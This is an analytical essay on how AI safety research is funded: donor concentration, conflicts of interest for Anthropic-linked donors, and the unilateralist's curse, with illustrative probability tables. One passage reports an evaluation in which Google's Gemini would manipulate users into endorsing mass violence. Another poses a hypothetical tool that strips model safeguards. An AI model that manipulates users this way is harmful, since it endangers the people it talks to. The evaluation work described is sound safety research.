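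The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a better comparison, because its panels consider the same applicants at the same time. The fund reports that in 2025 its Main Track recommended $43,000 for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network, its Freedom Track recommended $97,000 and its Fairness Track recommended nothing. Good Ventures, the dominant donor, has mostly not funded agent foundations, so the Main and Freedom panels reached a different conclusion. The Fairness evaluators may have disliked the project or had better uses for their much smaller budget.

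Manifund's records show individuals agreeing too. When Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, was about to run out of money in June 2025, four regrantors gave $115,000 of the $135,000 it raised, including $100,000 from Richard Ngo. If the other three gave equal amounts, the effective number of regrantors was about 1.3, so Apart depended mainly on one person's confidence in it. Another regrantor, Thomas Larsen, gave at least $10,000 to Lightcone, the group behind Lightcone Commons, and said it "can't get funded from many of the usual places". When regrantors agree on a group that the larger funders avoid, they are less likely to be deferring to those funders.

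### Five refusals of one applicant

The opposite case, in which every funder says no, matters more to a researcher. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for laws against catastrophic AI risks, sought money from Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic. All five turned it down, and it stopped operating in 2025. Its director then published some of their replies.

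Five refusals are stronger evidence against an applicant when the funders judge independently. Suppose half of applicants deserve funding, and each funder refuses 40% of the deserving ones and 90% of the others. One refusal lowers the chance that an applicant deserves funding from 50% to 31%, and five independent refusals lower it to less than 2%. If all five funders rely on the same opinion, the chance is still 31%.

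The replies give evidence both for and against independence. Open Philanthropy doubted the centre's political skill, while a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that it was blurring the distinction between the risk of extinction from AI and AI's everyday unreliability. These objections differ, which suggests that the two funders had formed separate views. But an evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said. The director also complained that funders had made too much of one person's loss of interest in the centre.

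The director also blamed the funders' similar backgrounds. He or she checked public profiles of their AI safety staff and found nobody who had made grants at a conventional foundation, and about four people with research backgrounds for each one with experience in political advocacy. Such teams could all undervalue lobbying for the same reason. Open Philanthropy hired a governance specialist in April 2025, shortly after it turned down the centre.

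These are a disappointed applicant's complaints, and others on the forum defended the funders. One commenter pointed out that funders often know things they can't publish, and that a warning from a trustworthy third party is a good reason to refuse. They generally advise against funding a group that others have declined unless the donor knows and disagrees with the others' reasons, or thinks little of their judgment. This is sensible for one donor with little time, but if every donor does it, the first refusal causes the rest, and later donors may count all of them as separate evidence.

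Published grants and rejection letters aren't enough to test the funders' judgment. For a better test, several funders could score the same fifty applications without seeing one another's scores, and outside experts could assess the projects that went ahead a few years later. In the meantime, a donor choosing between grantmakers could ask each one which projects it funded after Coefficient turned them down, and what it thought Coefficient had missed.

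## Which research agendas new money would reach

Some of the gaps in Coefficient Giving's funding are public knowledge. Its staff have described subjects that Good Ventures won't fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluator who estimated Good Ventures' share of the field also published a longer list of neglected work. If new money broadens the field, some of it should already have reached these gaps.

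### What Good Ventures leaves out

Some work goes unfunded because Good Ventures excludes certain subjects, however good the proposals are, or because US law limits what a private foundation can do to influence legislation and elections. A new donor can fund this work without disagreeing with Coefficient. Other work goes unfunded because Coefficient thinks it is too weak, and a donor who funds it has to disagree with that judgment.

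The evaluator says most agent foundations work falls below Coefficient's bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only 0.4% of its 2025 round for the Agent Foundations Field Network. It made a much larger matching offer to MIRI, where the field began, but that did little for agent foundations research because MIRI had moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The fund has operated since 2019, and no newer funder is known to have made a large grant in this area.

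Research on digital minds is about whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore the subject, but *An update from Good Ventures* gave it as an example of one that Good Ventures did not plan to fund at all, and the staff asked other interested donors to get in touch. Longview and Macroscopic now cover it. Manifund lists a Digital Minds Fund at Longview and names AI welfare as one of Macroscopic's three priorities within AI safety. These listings are weaker evidence than published grants, and it is unclear how much money either funder has given.

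Good Ventures also stopped funding several groups tied to the rationalist community, which grew up around the site LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. The evaluator named MIRI, LessWrong and LessWrong's parent organisation, Lightcone. Lightcone would now get up to $150,000 in platform fees from the money that Moskovitz, one of the two people behind Good Ventures, offered for the first round of Lightcone Commons.

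People disagree about how firmly Good Ventures avoids conservative policy groups. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but denied that it avoided everything even slightly right of centre. He called the boundaries fuzzy and thought they might shift. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one participant accepted that there was a large left-leaning bias but expected a strong enough proposal to overcome it in many cases.

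OpenAI, the company, has since funded the conservative American Enterprise Institute through a call for work on AI's economic and social effects (Chalfant 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). The institute may gain staff who understand AI, but the grant doesn't replace money for campaigning on catastrophic risk.

The clearest example of a newer funder stepping in is support for policy groups outside the United States. The evaluator had named the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as worth supporting. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records a $100,000 grant to it for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge also gave $301,600 to Future Matters in Berlin, which coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. The call from Astralis and Macroscopic,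 worth about $10 million, covers similar work.

The main shortage here may be of founders rather than money. A second funder can't support a policy group in Brazil, for example, if nobody has started one. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's staff put policy work in neglected countries first on their list of gaps, and said that funders rarely receive promising applications for most of the work they want done.

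Lobbying has attracted the largest new sums, mostly from one company, Anthropic, which has given $40 million to Public First Action, an advocacy organisation. Earlier, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that was receiving nothing from Open Philanthropy at the time.

New donors will also refuse to fund some kinds of work. Open Philanthropy's staff once described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders they advised. Yet some of the others had funded groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Several donors can together cover more of the field than one fairly flexible donor, as long as they don't all avoid the same things.

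### Why people worry about donors from AI companies

Anthropic's founders and staff might all avoid funding the same kinds of work, because their wealth depends on the company and they share beliefs with colleagues, both of which could shape what they consider useful. If so, testing AI models and technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would gain money, while campaigns to pause AI development and research critical of AI companies would lose out.

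The donors' wealth depends on Anthropic even after they give. A co-founder who honours the 80% pledge still keeps about $4 billion in shares at the offer price. An early employee who gives away half of her 100,000 shares keeps $4.15 million in shares.

That stake gives her less reason to steer her giving than one might think. Suppose a $1 million grant to a pause campaign would lower Anthropic's value by 0.001%. The employee would lose about $42 and the co-founder about $40,000. All of Anthropic's shareholders together would lose about $14 million. A donor who cared about the campaign would hardly notice the personal cost, while the company would have a strong financial reason not to make the grant. (The percentage is invented, but the losses keep the same proportions whatever it is.)

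Shared beliefs are therefore the more serious part of the worry. They can also grow out of self-interest without deliberate calculation, because people find it easier to believe that their work is good for the world. Transformer reports that critics see such motivated reasoning in an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. He favours approaches that get companies to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down".

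Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, makes the case mostly in terms of belief. He describes an "Anthropic Model of AI safety" with three assumptions:

- Researchers can align superintelligence, probably within a few years, if they have enough talent and money.
- Building more capable AI helps them do it, because it shows how advanced systems work.
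- Technical research lowers the risk of extinction more than activism, strict regulation, treaties or moral condemnation of the people building AI.

Miller rejects all three. He expects the new money to pay for "armies" of technical researchers whose work reassures the public while the companies race ahead. He expects none of it to go toward building support for a shutdown in the United States or raising awareness of the danger in China. He thinks a brilliant alignment project may do harm, because it will reassure legislators. In reply, an adviser to donors agreed that Anthropic money would go overwhelmingly to technical work, but thought alignment research was worth pursuing even if nobody can be sure the problem is solvable.

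This disagreement matters more than the donors' motives. People who accept the three assumptions will think a large increase in technical grants is money well spent, whoever pays for it, while those who reject them would object even if the donor had never owned a share in an AI company.

It is also hard to tell bias from agreement with the field. Transformer expects the biggest gains to go to groups whose evaluations feed into Anthropic's safety policy, to alignment research and to pragmatic work on governance. Coefficient already funds much of this kind of work, so unbiased donors who followed expert opinion would favour it too. Evaluations also don't always favour the companies. Founders Pledge describes a test by FAR.AI in which Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's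 compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. An Anthropic shareholder had no financial reason to object to that finding, but might object to a similar one about Claude.

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, thinks the distortion is already happening. According to Transformer, she has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient does have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. But a refusal alone doesn't prove her claim, since grantmakers who thought pause campaigns were ineffective would also have said no.

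If Elmore is right, new donors with the same bias would give her group nothing, which would leave its funding about where it is now. Its position relative to other groups would still get worse. If the field grew from $400 million to $2 billion, a pause movement with $10 million would fall from 2.5% of the total to 0.5%. Technical groups could outbid it for staff, and a senator's office looking for an AI expert would meet far more people who work with the companies than people who want to stop them. This is what Miller means when he predicts that people like him will "get squeezed out".

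Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, is less hostile to the donors. He told Transformer that he trusts most Anthropic employees to honour their pledges and called them "very smart and morally motivated", but he doubts that good intentions are enough. He thinks that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable in some way. His argument supports binding rules, which donations can promote but can't replace.

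### How far the replies go

One of the better replies also comes from Wenar, who would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees spent their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. An engineer who trains models can probably spot a worthless interpretability proposal faster than a foundation's programme officer. Her advantage is smaller in policy work, where she has no special training, and it disappears if she lets an advisory organisation choose for her.

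The employees also disagree with one another, at least about politics and causes. Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom safety advocates have backed. The donations show that some employees are willing to support regulation, though the sum is tiny compared with the employees' wealth and nobody in this group was campaigning for a pause.

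People with AI shares can also respond to outside arguments. After the Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluator published the list of neglected work, one reader reported selling $200,000 more OpenAI stock than planned to give quickly. The list included Lightcone and other groups that many AI companies would have little reason to help. One reader's response is very weak evidence about thousands of employees, but it does count against the idea that donors like these will fund only what suits their company.

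Anthropic's own giving is the best-funded reply. The company gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, which educates the public about AI and works with politicians of both parties (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic supports rules that would bind it as well as its rivals and let governments check AI companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

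Other parts of the programme suit Anthropic better, such as tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both would hold back competitors. Paying for regulation that Anthropic helped to design also doesn't show that it would pay for a campaign to halt its own research. But the gifts do disprove a crude version of the worry, that AI money never supports outside restraint.

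Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence an election. Transformer says the organisation backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. If it had planned to spend $5 million of other donors' money on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that instead and spend the $5 million on campaigns. The condition therefore limits the use of Anthropic's money more than it limits the organisation's total political spending.

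The legal form of the new donations may influence where they go as much as donors' beliefs do. Anthropic matches shares given to donor-advised funds, which can't pay for election campaigns and are hard to use for lobbying. An employee who wants a law passed would generally have to use her own money outside the fund, without a tax deduction or the match. Even an employee with no bias toward research therefore has a large incentive to fund it.

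### A donor's bias and a grantee's caution

Bias affects which groups a donor chooses, but even when the donor is fair, caution can affect what a group does with the money.

Suppose Anthropic employees provide a third of the interpretability researchers' budget, and the researchers discover that a safety technique Anthropic relies on doesn't work. Even if no donor has asked them to keep quiet, they might delay publication, soften the title, or spend the next year on a different company's model. They would be reacting to what they imagine the donors want, so finding more open-minded donors wouldn't solve the problem. Multi-year grants would help more, because the donors couldn't withdraw the money after an unwelcome result.

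A gift from the company creates more pressure than the same sum from its employees. Management can end the company's support with one decision, and the company has a much larger financial stake in the research. Fifty employees who give $20,000 each would make that decision separately. They may all read the same angry discussion at work, but some will probably admire a group that publishes bad news.

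Companies can also steer research by what they give. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of its own products, to people studying the safety of models whose weights are public. A researcher can use the credits to test whether fine-tuning (further training) improves a model's defensive skills more than its offensive ones, but not to pay rent or develop a mathematical theory. The company may not want to influence researchers' conclusions, but its offer favours experiments over theory.

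A company's gifts can also be hard to separate from its employees' gifts. Most of the shares in an early Anthropic employee's account came from the company's match. She chooses which grants to recommend, but a group that refuses corporate money has to decide whether a grant from that account counts as corporate.

### What recipients accept

Groups that may receive this money have very different policies. The table shows the policies that Transformer reported in March 2026, before Anthropic's listing. The groups may have changed them since.

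| Recipient | Money from AI companies | Money from the companies' staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses developers and deployers of the most advanced AI | Did not accept it from those companies' employees |
| Epoch AI | Accepts it from large AI labs | No rule reported |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | No rule reported | No published rule |

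METR told Transformer that its practice had generally been much stricter than this rule, and that it had declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". An evaluator of AI models needs both, because its finding that a model is safe is useful only if people who distrust the developer believe it.

Epoch AI's openness is easier to defend for a statistical estimate than for a safety verdict, because outsiders can check its published data on AI progress. That defence doesn't apply to confidential work, where readers have to trust the people who did it.

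A group without a published rule may still refuse some gifts, but it may have to write a rule after a large gift has arrived, when refusing would mean giving up money for salaries. It would be easier to decide before the employees' lock-up ends.

Strict rules also have a drawback for the field, because a group that refuses money from AI companies and their employees has fewer possible funders and may depend more on Coefficient. Tarbell publishes Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that Tarbell is becoming a funder too, and has pledged $10 million for coverage of AI by the end of 2027. Its rules may protect reporters from the industry's influence, but not from that of Coefficient, the field's dominant funder.

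Avoiding AI wealth altogether would be harder still. A group that rejected every donor who had invested in Anthropic would lose Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences as funders.

### If a testing group owned shares in the company it tests

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. It requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing, as both Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, and Transformer have pointed out.

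Suppose a nonprofit tests AI models on a budget of $10 million a year, and an Anthropic employee gives it 60,000 shares, worth about $5 million at the offer price. The nonprofit then finds a dangerous flaw in Anthropic's newest model. If publishing the finding cut the share price by 10%, the nonprofit would lose about $500,000.

It could avoid this by selling the shares as soon as it receives them. But a group that tests unreleased models may know things about a listed company that investors don't, and selling on that knowledge could break insider trading law. Accepting only cash is simpler. A donor-advised fund can sell the stock first and send the nonprofit the money.

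Holding cash instead of shares doesn't remove the larger conflict. If the same donors provide $5 million every year, offending them could cost the nonprofit ten times as much as the fall in the share price. The nonprofit would also have a reason to want Anthropic's shares to do well, because its donors may still hold many of them. A rule that covers only what the reviewer owns wouldn't address either problem. A better rule would also limit how much of the reviewer's budget can come from people with a stake in the company.

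The OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of OpenAI and plans to fund independent testing of AI models, has the same conflict on a larger scale. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that nonprofits and other foundations were concerned about its independence and accountability. The foundation's model safety grantmaker will make recommendations to its board, according to the job advertisement, so the final decision rests with people who also have power over OpenAI. The foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board in September 2026. He brings expertise that most foundation boards lack, but the foundation still owns part of OpenAI.

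### The grants so far

The next table groups some of the published gifts by subject. It leaves out Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which were already giving before the recent changes.

| Subject | Funder and recipients | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience, including model safety | OpenAI Foundation, recipients unpublished as of November 1 | More than $130 million |
| Community services, arts and local journalism | OpenAI Foundation, to 163 US nonprofits | $50 million |
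| Public education and policy | Anthropic, to Public First Action | $40 million |
| Evaluation of AI models | Founders Pledge, to FAR.AI, Apart Research and the EvalEval Coalition | $763,000 |
| Policy work and coordination by groups outside the US | Founders Pledge, to two groups | $401,600 |

The largest figure, $130 million, is the least informative about which research agendas will get money. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* doesn't say how much each of the programme's four areas will get. An even split would put about $33 million into model safety. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that the foundation now considers this only one part of the problem. In August, two months after it announced the $130 million, the foundation was still advertising for its first dedicated model safety grantmaker, so the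 first grants may be a poor guide to what that person will choose.

Most of the foundation's giving lies outside AI safety. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the $50 million programme, whose grantees can choose whether to use AI at all. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a New York Times report that the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. It has approved $1 billion in commitments over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that. Even if all the resilience money went to model safety, it would be 13% of those commitments.

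Founders Pledge put about two-thirds of its money into evaluations because of a deadline. The EU's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers over the most advanced models on August 2, 2026, and needed outside groups to develop tests of whether those models manipulate people. Critics of AI-company donors predict that Anthropic's employees will also favor evaluations, but donors can do so for ordinary reasons, and five grants are too few to establish a pattern.

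Grant labels also make it hard to tell how much money each agenda receives. One compilation of public records up to June 2026 lists only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, but $326 million of roughly $764 million for "field-building". Many groups that study interpretability presumably receive general support, and training programmes produce researchers who work on many different agendas. Relabelling a few large grants could shift tens of millions of dollars from one agenda's total to another's.

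None of these gifts comes from the accounts of Anthropic's employees, which are the main worry. Donor-advised funds let donors stay anonymous, so a grant from one of those accounts to PauseAI US might never appear under the employee's name. If recipients published how much they receive from people with a stake in each AI company, readers could see whether a group that embarrassed Anthropic kept its Anthropic donors the following year.

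## The case against having many funders

A new funder might support a good research agenda that Coefficient Giving has rejected, but it might also support a harmful one. Multiple funders can also pay for the same work twice, they compete for a small number of experienced grantmakers, and each can afford fewer specialists than one large funder could. The adviser who proposed the replacement test concedes most of this but still thinks the field needs several large funders.

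### When the most optimistic funder decides

Suppose a group wants $500,000 to publish a tool that strips the safeguards from AI models. The group hopes to embarrass companies into building better safeguards, but the tool would do far more harm than good. A careful funder might still have a 5% chance of wrongly approving the project. If ten such funders judge it independently, the group needs only one of them to make that mistake. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the group has about a 40% chance of getting its money.

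Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of N funders wrongly approves a harmful project with probability p, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the paper's model, the problem arises even though everyone wants the common good and is as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. As the group grows, the average of their estimates gets more accurate, but the highest estimate, which decides whether the project happens, gets further above the true value.

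The table sets this risk beside the benefit of extra funders. It assumes, as before, that each funder wrongly refuses 40% of good projects.

| Independent funders | Chance a harmful project finds a backer | Chance a good project finds a backer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 3 | 14% | 94% |
| 5 | 23% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The figures in both columns depend on the funders judging projects independently. If the ten funders' judgments had a correlation of 0.6, a harmful project would find a backer only 19% of the time, but a good one would find one only 76% of the time. The benefit of adding funders also levels off sooner than the risk. With independent judgments, going from five funders to ten raises a good project's chance of finding a backer by one percentage point and a harmful project's by 17.

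One funder's dominance does little to protect the field from cheap harmful projects, because most of the thirteen main funders could already afford to spend $500,000. If twelve of them each had an independent 5% chance of approving a harmful project of that size, it would have a 46% chance of being funded. Three more funders would raise that to 54%. Dominance offers more protection against expensive harmful projects. If only Coefficient could afford a harmful $100 million project, a second funder of its size would raise the chance of approval from 5% to almost 10%.

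Most bad research projects are useless rather than harmful. If the four interpretability researchers' new plan fails, a funder has lost $300,000, and the researchers will struggle to get a second grant. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) makes a similar point about drug discovery. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the danger. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such checks exist, as with small chances of disaster, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he thinks future AI involves all three.

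Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to favour people who acted alone, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, or that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. AI safety funders who treat another funder's refusal as a reason to refuse may also be deferring too much.

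### What the remedies cost

Funders can share evidence and reasoning before anyone pays. Suppose discussion made the ten funders unanimous but no more accurate. A harmful project would then find a backer 5% of the time instead of 40%, but a good project would go unfunded 40% of the time instead of almost never. In practice, discussion should also correct some mistakes, so fewer good projects would be missed. But people often still disagree after hearing the same facts, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share.

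A funder can also allow for the curse without talking to the others, by estimating what a project is worth if all of them have looked at it and said no. In the paper's example, projects' true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and funders' errors vary just as widely. A lone funder should back any project it rates above zero. Two funders should each require a rating of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1.

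Applying those thresholds to a harmful project worth −1 and a good one worth +1 gives these results:

| Funders | Harmful project finds a backer | Good project finds a backer |
|---|---|---|
| One, with a bar of 0 | 16% | 84% |
| Four, each with a bar of 0 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Four, each with a bar of 1 | 9% | 94% |

Four cautious funders do better than one on both counts, because four separate estimates contain more information than one, and they remain independent. But each now approves the good project only half the time, so a researcher may have to apply to several. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can apply the method exactly, since it requires a numerical value for each project and an idea of how many others are considering it. Even so, a funder who knows it is one of many can set a higher bar for backing something dangerous.

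A funder that defers follows the group's decision even if it privately disagrees. If five funders vote and a majority decides, a harmful project gets funded about 0.1% of the time. But a good project gets funded only 68% of the time, compared with 99% when one supporter is enough. A researcher with an unusual plan would lose most of the benefit of having extra funders.

The simplest kind of deference lets one member of the group decide, such as the tallest person in the paper's deliberately silly example. This remedy empowers a single decision-maker, contrary to the adviser's claim that none of the paper's remedies does, and in the paper's model it performs almost as well as raising everyone's bar. A single dominant funder works much the same way. Bostrom and colleagues dislike the rule because it does nothing about the chosen person's biases and errors. That supports the adviser's broader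 complaint that nobody can talk a lone funder out of a bad grant.

A narrower rule would let funders decide separately unless others thought a project dangerous. But if one objection were enough to stop a grant, the curse would work in reverse. If ten other funders each wrongly objected to 5% of good projects, together they would block 40% of them. Requiring two objections would cut that to 9% and still stop nearly every project that most funders recognised as harmful.

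Any such rule also gives established funders more power. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) discuss the objection that conformity helps already powerful groups work together. The published version leaves this objection out. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which any boss could destroy by leaving. AI safety funders have better motives, but if the five largest agreed that one of their critics was dangerous, that critic would need one of them to offer funding anyway.

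### Paying twice, or waiting

Suppose two funders both want a group of interpretability researchers to get the $300,000 it asked for, but neither knows what the other will do. Each is as likely to pay the full amount as to wait for the other. A quarter of the time both pay, so the researchers get twice what they asked for while another group goes short, and a quarter of the time neither pays. The researchers get the right amount only half the time.

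The adviser reports that two grantmakers sometimes make large grants to the same organisation, and that avoiding this takes both of them time. Applicants also spend time on each funder's investigation. A Coefficient investigation takes a group about 20 hours, so five similar ones would take about 100.

Some designs reduce these problems. On Lightcone Commons, funders split the cost of projects they both want, which prevents double payment and weakens the incentive to wait. According to *Lightcone Commons*, funders can simulate how they would share costs before they commit any money. If a funder then fails to pay, the platform tries to find a replacement funder for the affected groups. The shared application also saves applicants time.

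Funders can do all of this without sharing their opinions of a project. They need to know what others plan to pay, how much the group still needs and what its application contains. Coordination therefore reduces their independence much less than the remedies for the curse do. Two funders may still investigate the same group, but a second investigation is the main thing a second funder offers.

Coordination only works among funders who take part. When Lightcone Commons launched, it expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Its later forecast of $45 million is only about 2% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026. Grantmakers still allocate most of the money through private conversations with each other, or with no coordination.

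### Inexperienced grantmakers

New grantmakers will make more mistakes than experienced ones, as the adviser accepts, but they can still help researchers whom other funders reject. Suppose an experienced funder wrongly refuses 40% of good projects and approves 5% of harmful ones, while a new funder wrongly refuses 60% and approves 10%. If they judge independently, adding the new funder cuts the share of good projects left unfunded from 40% to 24%, but raises the share of harmful projects that get funded from 5% to about 15%. A new team could limit the damage by starting with subjects where a bad grant would only waste money.

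Hazell (2026) points out in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that grantmakers also recruit founders for new projects. A new grantmaker without contacts can do little recruiting at first, and may end up choosing among proposals that better-connected grantmakers have already passed over.

New funders could avoid these problems by hiring experienced people, but the adviser warns that this may start a "talent war". Hiring from Coefficient adds nobody to the field, and the recruits might spend months setting up an organisation instead of making grants. A donor can avoid some of this disruption by giving to an existing fund that has enough staff to distribute the money.

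The adviser also suggests looking outside the usual circles, where about 260,000 aid professionals have recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to check a budget or tell whether an organisation can deliver on its plans. Those skills would help with training programmes and policy groups, but less with the interpretability researchers, whose funder has to judge whether a mathematical approach is likely to work. The director of the Center for AI Policy, which five funders turned down, similarly argued that traditional foundations are often better at choosing grants within a cause.

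### Specialists in one large team

A large funder can hire specialists. Open Philanthropy published a guide to 21 directions in technical safety research, with links to hundreds of papers and about a hundred example projects. A fund with one or two staff could hardly have produced it, though small funds can now use it for free.

Even a large funder may lack specialists. Coefficient's technical team had three grant investigators in November 2025, so each would have had to cover seven of the 21 research directions. Providing two specialists for every direction, each at a different funder, would take 42 people. Hazell's estimate for the whole field is 30 to 60, including people who work on policy. For now, many second opinions will have to come from generalists or outside experts, and different funders may consult the same experts.

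Large funders also have disadvantages. The adviser argues that no single organisation is suited to making both $100 million and $100,000 grants, because they call for different deadlines, checks and attitudes to risk. The alternative is a chain of funders, in which small ones test ideas and larger ones expand the best. Coefficient is trying to make both large and small grants through Project Tailwind. If the large grants keep taking staff time from the small ones, that would support the adviser's view.

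### Is a handful the right number?

The adviser would prefer two funders like Coefficient Giving to one twice as big, and expects the new wealth to produce fewer than fifteen funders of comparable standing. These might include a foundation for each Anthropic co-founder and much larger versions of Longview and AISTOF. The adviser thinks these funders would hardly be acting unilaterally if they consulted one another.

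The adviser offers no data to show that a particular number of funders works best, but the earlier error rates can at least be used to test the idea. In the table below, the best number is the one that gives the largest surplus of good over harm. That number depends on how much damage the harmful projects would do if they all went ahead, compared with the benefit if all the good ones did.

| Total possible harm compared with total possible good | Best number of funders |
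|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 1 |
| Equal | 3 |
| One tenth | 6 |
| One hundredth | 9 |

A handful of funders is best over much of this range, but one is best when the possible harm is large enough. The effect of exceeding the best number depends on how the possible harm compares with the possible good. If the two were equal, a hundred funders would back nearly every harmful project and cancel out almost all of the good. If the possible harm were only a hundredth of the possible good, a hundred funders would do less than 1% worse than nine.

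The error rates are invented, and the model assumes that every funder considers every project and can afford it. It also assumes that funders don't become more selective as their number grows, though doing so would make having many funders safer. Its most useful implication is that the right number of funders depends on the subject. Mathematical theory could have many funders with little danger, while work on dangerous biology or on removing safeguards calls for few funders, or for a rule that they consult one another.

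The adviser is right that there isn't enough money for a hundred Coefficients at $1 billion a year each, but a small harmful project doesn't need a funder that large. About 2,600 Anthropic employees take part in donation matching. If each of them considered the same harmful project independently and had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly approving it, there would be a 93% chance that at least one would approve it. Few projects will reach that many donors, but a shared platform could show one project to hundreds of donors. A few large new foundations would add much less to this risk.

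The adviser's argument depends on funders judging good projects independently but acting together against harmful ones, and comparing notes makes them less independent. They could do both by discussing only the proposals that at least one of them considers dangerous. If they compared opinions on every application, a rejected researcher would benefit much less from having many funders to apply to.

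### Warren Buffett and the Gates Foundation

The adviser's main historical example is the investor Warren Buffett, who in 2006 promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building a similar foundation himself. The adviser considers this a cautionary tale, though people often praise it as putting results before ego. The adviser argues that a separate foundation would have added a second set of decisions and protected the field from scandal at the Gates Foundation, and that Gates could have paid for his foundation's work himself.

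Buffett's gift to the Gates Foundation concentrated a lot of money. The New York Sun's *Buffett Bets on Gates* put the first year's instalment at about $1.5 billion, more than the $1.4 billion the foundation had given in 2005. But Buffett also supported four family foundations, which had received more than $17 billion by July 2026, compared with more than $47 billion for the Gates Foundation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Buffett cuts off donations to Bill Gates’ charity after Epstein revelations* (2026). In a 2021 statement published by Berkshire Hathaway, his company, Buffett said that each foundation set its own course and that his involvement had "essentially been nil". He had been an inactive trustee of the Gates Foundation and was resigning. His money made the foundation much larger, but he did not add his own judgment to its decisions.

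The claim about Gates's own fortune is plausible. Fortune (2022) reported that the foundation had given away nearly $66 billion since 2000 and that Buffett's gifts came to about $45 billion, counting the later rise in the value of the shares. The foundation still had an endowment of $53 billion. Grants and endowment together came to $119 billion, or $74 billion without Buffett. That would have covered all the grants but left only about $8 billion for the future, unless Gates, then the world's fourth-richest person, had put in more. (This leaves out running costs and any investment returns on Buffett's money.)

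Buffett changed his plans in the order the adviser describes. In his 2006 letter he wrote of "irrevocably committing" shares throughout his life, and in late 2023 he still described his lifetime pledges as continuing until his death. In June 2024 he announced that the foundation would get nothing after he died. CNN's Hur, in *Warren Buffett has finally revealed what will happen to his money*, attributes this decision to his trust in his children's values, while Fortune (2024) relayed reports that he had become unhappy with the foundation's management. On July 14, 2026, he also left the foundation out of his yearly summer gift.

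Accounts of that last decision differ. *Warren Buffett drops Gates Foundation from his annual donations* (Isidore, 2026) reported that Buffett was withholding the gift during an outside legal review of the foundation's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A day later, Buffett called Gates's association with Epstein "distasteful" but said the decision had more to do with his children being ready to give away his fortune, according to *Buffet says that Gates' ties to Epstein are 'distasteful'* (Funk, 2026). None of these accounts mentions concern about concentrated philanthropy, and the adviser doesn't claim it was Buffett's main motive.

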